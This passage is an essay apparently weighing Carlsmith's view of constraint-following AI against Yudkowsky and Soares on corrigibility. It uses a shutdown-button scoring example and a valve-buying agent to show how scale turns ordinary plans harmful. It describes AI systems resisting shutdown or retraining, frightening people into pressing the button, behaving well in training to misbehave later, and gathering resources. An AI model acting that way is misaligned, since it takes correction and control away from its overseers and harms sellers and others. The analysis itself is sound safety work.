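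This depends on the AI using honesty as a filter rather than maximizing it. Carlsmith compares this with recognizing cats. A classifier with a slightly odd concept of a cat can still pick cats out of unfamiliar photos, but small errors in the concept matter much more if someone uses it to find the most cat-like image possible.

An honest person won't lie today even if telling the truth will lead her to tell five lies later, so she isn't trying to minimize the number of lies she tells over her lifetime. Carlsmith wants an AI to follow instructions in the same way, so that it accepts being switched off even though it can't follow any instructions afterwards.

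Carlsmith concedes that a company will want some of its systems to pursue long-term goals, such as making money over ten years, and that these goals will give the systems reasons to get around any constraint. An agent that won't lie may find a way to gain power without lying. If there are enough ways to take over, some may be open even to an agent with perfectly human standards of virtue. Constraints also need the right weight, because an agent will break weak ones when the stakes are high, while absolute ones may make it obsess over the tiny chance that something it says counts as a lie. Some systems might also behave well in training only to get the chance to misbehave later. Carlsmith calls relying on powerful systems with alien motives "extremely scary" and wants people to try very hard to avoid it.

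In *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they think such constraints are unlikely to last. They expect training for *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, to produce brittle substitutes that look right in tests but fail in a more capable system. They also think that the ability to solve hard problems is the ability to find ways around obstacles, including constraints.

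They illustrate the difficulty with an AI that should pursue one goal until someone presses a button, and then shut down cleanly. Suppose its score depends on how well it achieves the goal if nobody presses the button, and on how well it shuts down if somebody does. If it expects a score of 10 from working and 4 from shutting down, it has a reason to keep people from pressing the button. The developers could multiply the shutdown score by 2.5 to make both 10. But if the work then goes badly and the expected score from working falls to 7, the AI has a reason to get someone to press the button, perhaps by frightening them.

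This is a problem for an agent that maximizes one fixed score. Carlsmith's filter isn't that kind of agent, and several commenters on the post object that neither humans nor language models behave that way. Commenters also discuss experiments in which models resisted retraining or shutdown. One argues that confusion about the instructions explains some of this behaviour. A researcher from Palisade Research, which ran the shutdown experiments, replies that this doesn't explain all the results.

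Carlsmith complains that nobody has shown that a small error in an AI's standards for accepting correction would probably lead to catastrophe. The complaint is fair, but the lack of such an argument doesn't show that small errors are safe. The disagreement matters most for agents that work very hard toward distant goals, because an agent that handles one order and stops has little reason to look for a way around its constraints.

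Carlsmith's standard is easier to meet for the purchasing agent, and also less helpful. All three norms that fit the records could rule out a military coup, so the company doesn't have to choose between them to prevent one. But two of the three let the agent buy most of the valve market in some conditions, and doing so isn't obviously rogue behaviour if the company told the agent to make money. Carlsmith relies on instructions to rule out such plans, so either somebody has to foresee the plans or the agent has to interpret its instructions with common sense, which includes knowing a good deal about what people want.

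A separate reason not to put too much weight on learning values is that knowing them doesn't ensure acting on them. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if an AI had an excellent concept of goodness, nobody would know how to make it reliably pursue that concept. The collapse argument covers only what an agent has to know, not what it is disposed to do.

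### Human plans at a greater scale

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an agent is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it is powerful, well resourced and still running. This is true of people too, so ordinary human plans include gathering resources, persuading others and keeping options open. An AI that learned to plan from people would learn these steps. They are usually harmless in people because people can't take them very far.

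| Step | What a manager does | What the agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Gather resources | Orders six weeks' worth of spare valves | Orders every spare valve on the market |
| Persuade | Tries ten ways of putting an offer | Tries 10,000 and reuses the best |
| Keep options open | Asks one seller to reserve some valves for ten days | Asks every seller to reserve all their valves |

Persuasion shows how much scale can matter. Suppose one wording in a thousand gets a seller to agree to a deal they will bitterly regret. A manager who tries ten wordings has about a 1% chance of finding one. An agent that tries 10,000 is almost certain to find one, and can then use it on every seller. Neither has to intend any harm, and both follow the same plan of trying different wordings and keeping what works.

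Bargaining norms didn't need to forbid this, because the limits on a manager's time protected sellers. When an agent removes such a limit, it can follow every existing norm and still do damage that the norms never had to prevent, so a plan that resembles a human's can be unsafe at the agent's scale.

Some approaches give the agent no reason to object. If it judges each step by how often managers took it, each of the 10,000 reservations looks normal. A limit on the number of negotiations would stop the plan, but only if the company thought to set one. An agent that stops and asks would catch the problem only if it looked at its negotiations together. The trade's existing norms may permit each step. An agent that could predict how the trade would judge the steps has a better chance of catching the problem, since sellers would presumably be furious to learn that they had all reserved their valves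 for the same buyer.

Role norms also help, because a buyer doesn't need to reserve 100,000 valves to buy 400. Carlsmith's filter would reject a plan to gather resources in order to resist shutdown, but it might allow a plan to gather valves. An agent that knew all human values could object to every bad version of these plans, but nobody knows how to build such an agent.

To see what is wrong with reserving every valve, a person or an agent has to notice what the old limits protected, such as a rival's chance to buy. Noticing this takes some understanding of what people care about, but not a complete theory of it.

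### How much of human values?

The collapse argument can support three conclusions of very different strength:

- *Some inference about values.* Somebody has to judge what people care about before an agent can generalize safely.
- *A narrow set of norms.* The agent itself has to infer certain norms, such as not deceiving people, not resisting correction and keeping to its job.
- *The whole of human values.* The agent has to learn everything that people care about, and how they would weigh it in any situation.

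The case for some inference about values is strong, because the company needs it to decide which of the agent's powers to limit, which purchases the agent should ask about, and whether reserving valves is as bad as buying them. But people can make many of these inferences themselves, as the developers did when they wrote the reasons for the training experiments, and tell the agent the results so that it needn't infer them from behaviour.

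The case for a narrow set of norms is reasonable if people can still correct the agent. The agent must recognize the worst options without asking, because it may not get another chance, and must know when a decision is outside its job. Whether these norms would be enough depends on who is right in Carlsmith's dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares, and on how quickly people can update the norms.

The argument doesn't establish that every agent needs to learn all of human values. Every new situation may require some knowledge of what people value, but it doesn't follow that an agent needs all that knowledge in advance, since it may face only some of those situations.

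The more kinds of situations an agent must handle well, the closer it comes to needing to learn all human values. *What is narrow value learning?* ranks systems by the range of situations in which they behave well. A system at the narrow end learns what food someone likes. A broader one learns a person's life goals and helps achieve them, and the broadest behaves well everywhere, which comes close to having learned all human values. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that almost every choice a superintelligence makes would be unprecedented, it would need new knowledge of human values almost constantly, and might act too fast for anyone to supply it.

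The purchasing agent is far from that. The company can limit the agent's budget, tell it to buy only what the company needs, and have it call the senior buyer before it reserves or buys more than a small share of any market.
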